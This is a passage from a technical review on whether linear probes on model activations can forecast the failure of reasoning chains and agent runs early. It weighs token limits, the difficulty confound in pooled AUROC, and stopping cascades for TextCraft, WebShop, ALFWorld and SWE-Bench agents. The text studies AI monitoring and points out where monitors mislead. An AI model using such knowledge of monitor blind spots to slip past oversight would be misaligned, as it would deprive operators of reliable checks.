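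On their own, the early accuracies of 65% at the 10% point and 69% at the halfway point are also weak evidence of an early signal, because most intermediate answers were right. The share was 77% in the training data and about 70% in the test data, judging by the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for this model. Always guessing "right" would be correct about as often as the probe at the halfway point, and more often than the probe at 10%. The probe may still rank the answers better than chance, since its training compensated for the imbalance and did not aim purely for accuracy.

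The probe in this experiment predicts only whether the next intermediate answer will be correct. The pieces averaged 615 tokens, so a forecast halfway through a piece comes roughly 300 tokens before the answer, and one at 95% comes about 30 tokens before it. Chains averaged six or seven pieces, so they usually continue well past that answer. A chain can still succeed after a wrong intermediate answer, because the model may correct the mistake later.

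Zhang and colleagues applied their probe after each intermediate answer rather than before it. They took completed chains on MATH and cut each one at the first answer whose predicted probability of being correct reached a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full chains. A cutoff of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Always stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

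These savings come from stopping a chain once the probe rates its answer as likely correct. A chain that never produces such an answer runs to its end, so the method saves nothing on failing chains, which are the ones a failure monitor is meant to stop. The experiment is good evidence that models keep reasoning after they have found the right answer, but it doesn't show how early one could give up on a chain.

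### Wrong, or only unfinished?

Every experiment needs a limit on how many tokens the model may write, and a model that reaches the limit before answering is usually marked wrong. If the limit is low enough that this happens often, the correctness label partly reflects whether the chain was short enough to finish, and a probe can score well by predicting length.

David limited chains to 512 tokens, which is very low for a reasoning model. Judging by the success rates on easy and hard problems, about 620 of the 1,500 chains failed, and 566 were still running at token 512. Unfinished chains could therefore make up as many as nine in ten failures, but David does not say how many of them were marked wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model in Zhang and colleagues' early-exit test had a limit of 10,000 tokens and solved 88.6% of its MATH problems, compared with about 59% for Qwen3-8B in David's study.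 The mix of problems was different, but the difference in limits probably explains much of the gap.

The effect of a token limit depends on the model. Bulut had two small models attempt MATH problems of intermediate difficulty from scratch under different limits, excluding problems that a model could solve almost immediately. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Ministral-3 went from solving 0% of the problems to solving 79%, while Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12%. So most of Ministral-3's failures at the lowest limit came from having too few tokens, but Gemma-4 failed for other reasons.

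A much higher token limit doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, let the Qwen-7B version of DeepSeek-R1 write up to 10,000 tokens on each of 200 AIME problems. The model got 96.5% of the 113 chains it finished right, compared with 11.5% of the 87 it didn't finish. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended, it got all 11 finished chains right and all 19 unfinished ones wrong. Predicting failure in this setting is nearly the same as predicting that the model won't finish within the token limit.

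There is good evidence that a probe can estimate the length of a response before the model starts writing it. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the question's activations can predict the number of reasoning tokens. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a similar probe on the last prompt token of ordinary chat models. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, its estimates of answer length were off by 115 tokens on average, compared with 166 for always guessing the median.

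Part of this comes from the wording of the question. On GSM8K, a regression on the question's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median. In the Parity task from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), the reasoning usually gets longer in proportion to the input, so a probe can predict its length from the size of the problem. A probe in David's experiment could do the same with problems that look as if they need a long solution.

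The low limit can't explain all of David's result, though. Bulut repeated the design on public chains with a limit of 32,000 tokens and still got an AUROC of 0.85 at the fourth token. Bulut's score then fell to about 0.55 by token 32, while David's stayed near 0.8. The low limit may have kept David's score high, since expected length stays relevant as long as the chain might run out of tokens. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and problems.

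Early probes are poor at predicting whether the model will finish when the token limit is far away. Oladri and colleagues tested probes at nine positions between 50 and 300 tokens, on AIME chains that took almost 4,900 tokens on average when they finished. The AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.62. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. A baseline that used the entropy and repetitiveness of the text scored 0.035 lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

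A problem's position in the exam would have been a better predictor than the probes. AIME problems get harder from 1 to 15, and in Oladri and colleagues' first run, the last five accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished chains but only 18 of the 113 finished ones. Using only that distinction gives an AUROC of about 0.66. The probes used a second run of the same problems, in which slightly more chains finished, but they still probably detected little about the individual chain.

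*Knowing Before Saying* also used a limit of 512 tokens. Llama's chains averaged 402 tokens on Olympiad problems and 287 on AQuA, so the Olympiad chains probably hit the limit more often. Their outcomes were also the easiest to predict before the first token. When the researchers stopped the model 99% of the way through a chain, only 57% of its Olympiad answers matched the final one, compared with 81% on AQuA and 88% on Cn-K12. Many Olympiad chains may have been cut off before they reached an answer, but the model may also just have responded badly to the interruption. Scores for finished chains alone would show whether the token limit explains the results in this study and David's.

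### Percentages and token counts

*Knowing Before Saying* places its checkpoints at percentages of the chain, so chains of different lengths are easy to compare. But a live monitor can't use such checkpoints, because the final length isn't known while the chain is still running. It can't use Zhang and colleagues' percentages either, because nobody knows in advance when the next intermediate answer will come.

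Checkpoints set at a percentage of the chain's length can also leak information about the future. Suppose a successful chain has 200 tokens and a failed one hits the 512-token limit. The 50% checkpoint is at token 100 in the first chain and token 256 in the second. A probe that can detect a token's position from its hidden state could then infer each chain's final length, and so which one will hit the limit. A live monitor wouldn't have this clue, because it would read both chains at the same position. The flat Olympiad curve suggests that the probe in *Knowing Before Saying* didn't gain much this way, but the design can't rule it out.

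Absolute positions, such as the 100th token, avoid both problems because a monitor can count tokens as they appear. However, chains that end before a given position drop out of the sample. David's sample shrank from 1,500 chains at the fourth token to 566 at the 512th, and the remaining chains were mostly on hard problems. The overall AUROC declined at later positions, but David attributes most of the decline to the changing sample, because the AUROC stayed roughly constant within the easy problems and within the hard ones. When David kept only long chains, the AUROC at the early positions stayed above 0.84.

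Estimates of lead time also depend on which chains are in the sample. A good score at token 512 doesn't reflect how well the probe predicts failures that ended before then. An evaluation would be more informative if it included every chain at every position, using the last forecast for chains that have finished, or at least reported the share of failures still to come. If a system has a fixed token limit, the number of tokens left is always known, so it can be used as an input.

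### Estimating how much is left

A monitor could use percentage checkpoints if a probe could tell how far along a chain is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on chains for about 25,000 mathematics questions. They labeled each token by the tenth of the chain it fell in and trained linear probes to predict the label. The best probe for each model was right 30% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B, 31% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 36% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for guessing. Wrong predictions were usually close, with an average error of 1.1 to 1.6 tenths of the chain.

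Accuracy fell to between 14% and 25% on chains longer than 16,000 tokens, where an estimate would be most useful. The researchers had left these chains out of the training data.

A much simpler method does almost as well. It estimates how far along a chain is by dividing the current token count by the average chain length for the problem set. On DeepScaleR's chains for three benchmarks, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points on average and the simple method by 18.5. On the few chains above 16,000 tokens, the best simple method was slightly more accurate than the best probe, with an error of 31.3 points against 32.0. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may largely be picking up token position and typical length rather than how close the model is to a solution.

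Some of the error is unavoidable because the model samples its tokens, so the same prefix can lead to a short chain or a long one. To measure this, the researchers sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 prefixes per model and compared the progress they implied. The average deviation was 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Both are far below the error of any method they tried, so better estimates should be possible. Training Qwen3-4B to write its own progress reports reduced the average error across the three benchmarks to 16.1 points, about six times the deviation between its continuations.

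Merzouk and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model had left to write. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a probe that read the hidden states at every token was off by 110 tokens on average. Estimating the length once from the prompt, then subtracting one for each token written, gave an error of 123. Reading the later hidden states helped in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, much of the information was available before the model started writing.

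On GSM8K, the probe's estimate for Qwen3-4B jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", but barely changed at other words in similar positions. The model's hidden state may encode that more work is coming, or the probe may have just learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears. The experiment, which covers 55 occurrences in 45 answers, can't distinguish between these explanations.

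Merzouk and colleagues also included only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. This excluded about 15% of Llama's answers to MATH and more than 30% of its answers to OpenThoughts, a set of problems that call for longer reasoning. The estimates are therefore untested on the longest chains. Until tests show that they work on those chains, directly observable checkpoints, such as a token count or a completed intermediate answer, are a better choice for a live monitor.

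## How early in an agent run can a probe predict failure?

In the best published cases, a probe needs only one turn to rank agent runs well by likelihood of failure. In others it needs two or three turns, and one of the highest scores may come when little of the run is left to save. Researchers also forecast different things, from the failure of the whole run to the state of a program 25 steps later, so their lead times are only roughly comparable.

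### The first rounds of a run

Ruan and colleagues ran the most complete test of early forecasting, using 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. In TextCraft, the agent has up to 20 rounds to make a target item, often by first making its ingredients. In WebShop, it has up to 10 rounds to buy the right product.

Each of the first six rounds has its own logistic probe, trained on the runs still going at that point. The probe uses activations from the end of the action, before the environment responds, so a forecast in round 1 is based on the task description and one action.

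In TextCraft, that was enough for an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 with Qwen3-1.7B. The signal came later in WebShop. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591, reached 0.896 by round 3 and later exceeded 0.92, while Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance for the first two rounds. Early prediction may be harder in WebShop because the agent usually starts with a search, before it has seen any products.

Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only simple measures of the agent's behavior: how probable its tokens were, how much it had written, how long the prefix was, and how many earlier rounds had produced error messages. This classifier was barely better than chance in round 1 and became informative around rounds 3 to 4, when many of the shorter runs had already finished. The round 1 comparison favors the probe, because the classifier has no earlier rounds to count errors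 from and its inputs exclude the task's text. A predictor based on that text would have been a harder test for the probe.

All these scores are pooled over many tasks. They may largely reflect which tasks are hard, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors score only 0.50 to 0.55 when they compare runs of the same task.

### From a score to a stopping rule

To save computation, an operator has to choose the failure score at which the system stops a run. The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues measure this with recall, the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor allows to finish, and the user sets a target for it, such as 90%.

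Their stopping rule checks the probe's failure score after each of the first six rounds and stops the run if the score is above that round's threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using the scores of successful runs on a fifth of the tasks, which they set aside for calibration.

Suppose 80 successful calibration runs reach a gate, and a certain threshold would let 78 of them through. The observed pass rate is 97.5%, but the true rate could be lower. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives a cautious estimate of 92.3%. If that were the true rate, at least 78 of 80 runs would pass only 5% of the time. Each gate has a recall budget, which is the minimum allowed value for this bound. The gate uses the lowest threshold that meets the budget, because a lower threshold stops more runs.

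With 80 successful runs and a budget of 90%, the gate can stop three of them, which gives a bound of 90.6%. With a budget of 95% it can't stop any, since stopping even one lowers the bound to 94.2%. A budget of 98% can't be met even if all 80 pass, because the bound is then only 96.3%. The gate then switches itself off.

This caution reduces the savings somewhat. With a single gate at round 1 and a 95% recall target, a conformal rule that controls recall only on average saved more computation, but recall fell to 93.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The Clopper-Pearson gate kept average recall above 96% for all three models.

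### Why six safe gates don't make a safe cascade

A successful run has to pass every gate. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones. With six such gates, the combined rate could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, and the operator can't calculate it from the individual pass rates alone.

To guarantee 90% recall over six gates in the worst case, each gate would have to pass at least 98.3% of successful runs. Showing that for just one gate takes about 180 successful calibration runs, but the calibration set has only 160 runs, including failures. The 5% risk of error in each bound also adds up, to as much as 30% over six gates.

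Ruan and colleagues instead search over combinations of budgets. Each gate's budget can be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% turns the gate off. With six gates, that makes 6^6, or 46,656, combinations. For each one, they set the thresholds on the calibration tasks, simulate the cascade on a separate validation set containing a fifth of the tasks, and record the recall and the tokens saved. They choose the combination that saves the most tokens while keeping recall at least two percentage points above the target. They test it on the remaining 60% of the tasks, and repeat the whole procedure with 20 random splits.

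The two-point margin is needed because the best of 46,656 combinations will have done well on the validation set partly by luck. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, recall on the test tasks fell short of the target in up to 12 of the 20 splits without the margin, and in at most 4 with it. Average recall was close to the target for every pairing of model and environment. But an operator deploys a single cascade, and for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft the chance of missing the target was still as high as one in five with the margin.

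### What it takes to certify a cascade

An operator who needs a guarantee can freeze the chosen cascade and test it once on new runs. The size of the search no longer matters, because the search didn't use these runs.

If the cascade's true recall is r, the chance that n successful runs all survive is r^n, assuming the runs are independent. The Clopper-Pearson bound for a perfect result is the r that makes this chance 5%:

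r = 0.05^(1/n)

For 114 successful runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/114), or about 0.974. So 114 successes can't certify a recall above 97.4%, even for a cascade that never stops a run. If a cascade stops one of the 114, the bound drops to 95.9%. Certifying 98% takes at least 149 successes, and certifying 99% takes at least 299. An agent that succeeds in 22% of its runs would need about 670 attempts to produce 149 successes.

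The certificate that Ruan and colleagues call exact assumes that runs are independent, but eight tries at the same task aren't. If the probe's score depends mostly on the task, the cascade will tend to pass or stop all eight together, and 114 successes from 20 tasks are then much weaker evidence than 114 successes from 114 different tasks. The bounds for the individual gates have the same weakness. Collecting only one certification run per task would fix the certificate but would require many more tasks.

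### How much computation the cascade saves

The certificate is optional, and Ruan and colleagues' reported savings rely on the two-point margin instead. The table gives the percentage of generated tokens saved at different recall targets, averaged over the 20 splits. In this table, the cascade's scores combine the probe with the behavioral measures. The "best single gate" can act at only one round, which the same search selects.

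| Environment | Model | Best single gate, 90% | Cascade, 90% | Cascade, 95% | Cascade, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

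Stopping a random tenth of the runs at the start would save about 10% of the tokens at 90% recall, so the cascade does far better than chance in every row. Its advantage over a single gate is largest for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, where the signal takes a few rounds to appear.

At 90% recall, the operator loses one success in ten, so an agent that used to succeed in half of its runs would succeed in 45%. Raising the recall target to 97% removes more than half of the savings in every row except the first, where they fall from 60.2% to 31.6%. Results also vary widely between splits, with standard deviations of 7 to 16 percentage points at the 95% target, so one deployed cascade could save much less than the average.

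Most of the savings depend on the activations. At 95% recall, the behavioral measures alone saved 9.9% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, and the probe alone saved 41.6%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, they saved 24.8% and 42.2%. Combining the behavioral measures with the probe did not improve on the probe alone.

Tokens saved aren't the same as money saved. Ruan and colleagues obtained the activations by feeding finished transcripts back through the model, and they did not measure the time or cost of monitoring live runs. They do give a formula for the number of monitored runs needed to pay back the set-up cost:

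N = C_data / (s·C − C_mon)

C_data is the cost of collecting the training runs and fitting the probes, C is the average cost of a run without monitoring, s is the share of C saved, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one run. If C_data equals the cost of 800 ordinary runs and monitoring is free, a saving of 60.2% recovers the data cost after about 1,330 runs. A saving of 10% would take 8,000 runs.

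### Weak savings and a near-perfect score in ALFWorld

*ReAct* (2022) includes a typical failure from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. It finds the knife but tries to clean it before going to the sink. The environment returns "Nothing happens", and the agent gets stuck repeating the same commands.

Ruan and colleagues used ALFWorld as a stress test, with 477 runs per model on 120 tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of its runs. The early probe had an AUROC of 0.815 for this model, but with a 95% recall target the cascade saved only 10.7% of the tokens, and recall averaged 94.3%. In TextCraft, the round 1 probe for Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same AUROC, but the cascade saved 26.8% of the tokens, so AUROC is a poor guide to how many tokens a cascade will save.

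For Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.764 and the savings were only 2% to 4%, probably largely because the model succeeded just 106 times, which leaves about 21 successful runs for calibration. Even if all 21 pass a gate, the bound is 0.05^(1/21), or 0.867, so the gate can meet only the loosest budget, 85%. The cascade then does almost nothing, as Ruan and colleagues intended when data are scarce. This protects the successful runs, but it also means that the method helps least with an agent that fails most of the time.

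In the same environment, *Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.989 for linear probes that predicted failure three steps in advance in an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, far above a baseline that used the agent's behavior. Ruan and colleagues' 0.815 was for an early forecast, and this difference in timing may explain much of the gap. Failing agents in ALFWorld often repeat one action until they run out of steps, as *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) describes for runs with a limit of 50. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gives an example with more than 30 repetitions. If failure means reaching a 50-step limit, a forecast three steps ahead comes at step 47, long after the agent got stuck.

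A probe can detect nearly all failures and still raise most of its alarms after the failure has begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) measured this in models that fall into repetitive loops while writing. On Mistral, probes detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. On Apertus and Llama, the probes warned of more than half of the loops in advance.

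*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise successful steps in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, using Llama2-7B. The agents often kept drifting towards failure after going wrong. If agents rarely recover, a probe that detects the first serious mistake comes close to predicting that the run will fail.

### Does the ALFWorld probe just count steps?

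If failing agents run until the step limit and successful ones finish sooner, the step number alone predicts failure. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, decoded the step number almost perfectly from hidden states in ALFWorld, so a probe can easily use it to predict failure.

*Goal-Drift Probes* includes a control for this. It removes from the activations whatever a straight-line relationship with the step number can explain. In effect, each number in the hidden state is replaced by

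h′ = h − (a + b·t)

where t is the step number and a and b come from a linear fit. The probes still scored at least 0.939 at every layer, so a signal that grows steadily with each step can't account for the result.

The subtraction doesn't remove nonlinear relationships with step number. For example, if one of the numbers stays at 0 until step 30 and then jumps to 1, some of the jump remains after the subtraction, and a probe could use it to tell that a run has gone on for a long time. Comparing failed and successful runs at the same step number would be a stronger control, but it still wouldn't distinguish forecasting a failure from detecting a loop that has already started.

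*Goal-Drift Probes* also tested its probes on several kinds of new data. On task types missing from the training data, the mean AUROC was 0.99, so the probe is unlikely to have merely learned that, say, heating tasks usually fail. The score was 0.88 to 0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate ALFWorld split. Surprisingly, new task types were easier than new collections. Something specific to the original collection probably raised the 0.989, and about 0.9 is a better estimate for new runs. On Llama-3-8B, the method scored 0.97 to 0.98.

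None of these tests compares a failed and a successful run of the same task. Probes could also decode which task the agent was doing with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, so the activations contain much of the information needed to forecast failure from the task alone. Every test also uses only ALFWorld, and a probe's performance can drop sharply when conditions change. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), the AUROC of a probe on a robot-control model fell from 0.972 to 0.689 under a different visual disturbance.

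### Forecasting the state of a program

Coding agents work for much longer than the agents in TextCraft or WebShop. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. Two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems with tests.

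The researchers saved the program after every edit, checked it for four properties, and trained linear probes to detect these properties from the hidden states. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for the current program, first for Laguna-XS.2 and then for Qwen3.6.

| Property of the current program | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
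| It passes all the benchmark's tests | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.84 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.79 |

The first property was hard to detect on SWE-Bench Verified, where more than 92% of the labels were positive. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Probes for the two correctness properties also worked on the other benchmark without retraining, though their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 lower.

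Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each number of steps ahead, up to 50, to predict a property of the program as it would exist that many steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass all the tests started at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and to about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. The researchers conclude that the agent represents programs it hasn't written yet, up to roughly 25 steps in advance.

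At least part of this result has simpler explanations. The median run has only two edits, so the program ten steps later is often the same as the current one, and a probe that reads the current program would then also predict the later one. Before the first edit, every position in the run has the label of the original program, which fails the tests because the agent's job is to fix it. A probe could therefore beat chance by detecting whether the agent has started editing. It could also do so by detecting task difficulty, which would explain why the score levels off above chance (0.5).

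As a control, Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. Shuffling destroys all of these patterns at once, so it can't show which of them the probe was using. It would be more informative to test only positions where an edit is about to change the label, and to compare the probe with a rule that assumes the program will stay as it is.

An AUROC of 0.55 is also too low to justify stopping a run, even if the researchers' interpretation is right. A program that fails its tests 25 steps later doesn't necessarily mean a failed run, because the agent may still fix it. The look-ahead test left out the last 50 steps of each run, which excluded shorter runs entirely. The same pattern of decline appeared in a check up to 15 steps ahead, which kept nearly all runs.

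### When an agent has settled on an approach

Hidden states can also reflect whether an agent has settled on an approach to the task. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied this by having Llama-3.1-70B use search tools to answer 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each. For each question, they measured the cosine similarity between the ten runs' hidden states at step 4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

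The runs varied less in length when the hidden states were more similar (correlation −0.35). Mehta and Datta chose this step and layer by searching 55 combinations, but the result remained significant after they corrected for the search. They found the same relationship in two other models, and a much stronger one (−0.83) on a set of yes-or-no questions.

A monitor needs several parallel runs of the same question to measure this similarity. With three runs, a classifier predicted whether a question's runs would be stable or variable with an AUROC of 0.81, though that figure appears to come from an easier version of the test that leaves out the middle 60% of the questions. With all ten runs, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.97 on the easier version but only 0.73 when all questions were included.

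Stable runs can be consistently wrong. On 21 questions, the agent was nearly always wrong and usually gave the same answer. Average similarity was 0.932 for these questions and 0.903 for the 62 it mostly got right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Probes trained to predict whether a single run would be correct did no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.56.

Mehta and Datta say these probes failed because correctness depended mostly on the question. The agent got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. But a probe that could detect a question's difficulty should do well on such data. The probes more likely failed because they had only 100 questions to learn from, while each hidden state contained 8,192 numbers.

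Much of the similarity also comes from what the agents have read. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and later behave similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the full text, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. An operator could compare the retrieved documents instead, without access to the activations.

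Making the agent settle on a strategy earlier didn't make it more accurate. When the researchers told it after step 3 to commit to a strategy, run length varied 28% less than after a neutral message of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral message and 92.3% with neither. The similarity measure might help an operator decide where to use more samples, but it doesn't justify stopping a run as a failure or accepting its answer as correct.

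### Comparing the lead times

The table compares how much of the run was left at the time of each forecast. It uses rounds or steps as a stand-in for cost because none of these researchers report the average share of cost remaining at that point.

| Source | Environment | Model | What the score predicts | AUROC | Steps ahead | Share of steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | failure of the run | 0.86 | up to 19 | up to 95% |
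| Ruan and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | failure of the run | 0.90 | up to 7 | up to 70% |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | failure of the run | 0.99; about 0.9 on new collections | 3 | 6% if the run lasts 50 steps |
| Silva and colleagues | SWE-Bench Verified and Pro | Laguna-XS.2, a medium-sized model | whether the program will pass its tests | 0.55 and 0.65 | 25 | 25% to 50% for runs of 50 to 100 steps |
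| Mehta and Datta | HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-70B | whether run lengths will vary | 0.81 from three runs | about 8 | about two-thirds |

The shares for TextCraft and WebShop are upper limits because many runs end well before the last permitted round. The number of tokens the cascade saved is a better measure of how useful those forecasts were.

Probes have scored high early in a run only on models with at most 7 billion parameters, in simulated environments with at most 20 rounds. Stopping failing runs early could save much more computation in Silva and colleagues' longer coding runs, but the signal there was weak 25 steps ahead. Text-based monitors have also performed poorly at forecasting failure early in coding runs. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 such runs in *Continue or Restart?* and found that after 20,000 tokens, these monitors did no better than chance when comparing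 attempts at the same task.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that when agents did long research tasks, measures of the model's uncertainty predicted failure only weakly until 80% to 90% of the run was over. Ruan and colleagues' probes gave useful forecasts much sooner, but on shorter and simpler tasks. Testing both methods on the same long runs would show how much of the difference comes from using activations and how much from the tasks.

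## Does the probe read the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem?

Early in an attempt, probes seem to detect mostly how hard the problem is. When researchers compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem, AUROC usually falls to between 0.5 and 0.6. This is a serious concern for the results described so far, because nearly all of them are pooled over many tasks.

### Same-task pairs and cross-task pairs

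AUROC is an average over pairs of one failed and one successful attempt. Some pairs come from a single task and the rest combine two tasks. Averaging each group separately and weighting it by its share of the pairs gives

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. A task with P failed attempts and N successful ones supplies P × N such pairs, so

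w = (sum of P × N over all tasks) / (total failures × total successes)

This identity holds for any score, whether it comes from activations, text or a coin toss.

A run-blind predictor scores the task without using information from the current attempt, so every attempt at the same task gets the same score. Its within-task AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, and any pooled AUROC above 0.5 comes from comparing attempts at different tasks.

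If each task has only one attempt, no task has both a failure and a success, so w is zero. The pooled AUROC then compares only attempts at different tasks, so on its own it can't show that a probe detects anything about the attempt. David's score of 0.84 after four tokens has this limitation because it comes from one chain per problem.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two coding tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved one of them in nine runs out of ten and the other in one run out of ten. Suppose a run-blind predictor gives each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs, with half a point for each tie:

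| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |

The points add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. In the formula, w is 0.18, the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988.

With only two tasks, w is unusually large. With 50 tasks of each kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs would come from the same task, and the predictor would still score 0.900. If it ranked all 900 correctly and nothing else changed, its score would rise to only 0.902. In the agent data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, less than 0.07% of pairs came from the same task.

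A probe that detects how an attempt is going would also do better on pairs of attempts from different tasks, which would raise its pooled AUROC. But a better estimate of difficulty could produce the same rise, so we can't tell from pooled AUROC alone which of the two the probe has learned.

Measures of certainty computed from next-token probabilities have the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on five models in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. In every case, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

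### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how well a predictor can do on real data using only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. The data were 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems. The predictor scored each solution by the share of R1's other solutions to that problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 0 or 1.

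This crude predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, although it used neither the wording of the problem nor the solution it was scoring. Bulut puts the published scores of probes on reasoning chains between 0.79 and 0.95, so 0.873 is in the middle of the range. The result isn't specific to mathematics, since the same method reached 0.917 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, using 256 answers by Llama-3.3-70B to each of 64 questions.

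This predictor can't work on a new problem because it needs graded attempts at that problem. It is useful as a benchmark for how well difficulty alone predicts failure.

The predictor also depends slightly on the current attempt's outcome, because its score leaves that attempt out. In the Django example, a successful run at the easier task has eight successes among the other nine runs, while the failed run has nine out of nine and so looks safer. The same reversal occurs in every task with mixed results, which makes the predictor's within-task AUROC 0 by construction. An AUROC of 0.5 is still the right reference for having no information about the attempt.

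### The same probe, compared within problems

Bulut next tested an actual probe, using a public collection of solutions by the Qwen-7B version of DeepSeek-R1. The collection contains 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, which allows a within-task comparison. Bulut ran the saved text through the model again to get the hidden states, then followed David's procedure, keeping all solutions to a problem on the same side of the split.

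At the fourth token, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight solutions per problem, close to David's score. The within-task comparison used all 256 solutions to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Those problems accounted for 94% of the failures in the collection. The same probe scored 0.496 on them (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527).

That average gives more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs, as the identity requires, gives 0.515, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562. Either way, the result is consistent with guessing and rules out an average much above 0.56.

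The table shows how the scores changed as the model wrote more. The last column is for a second probe, explained below.

| Tokens written | Pooled | Within task | Within task, problem-centered probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

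The first probe's within-task score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions Bulut tested. The sample stayed the same up to token 128, so chains dropping out can't explain the fall in the probe's pooled score. Bulut attributes the fall to traces of the prompt that are present in the first few hidden states and fade as the model writes. The model can still draw on the problem, but the last-layer states of the latest four tokens apparently contain less and less information about how hard it is.

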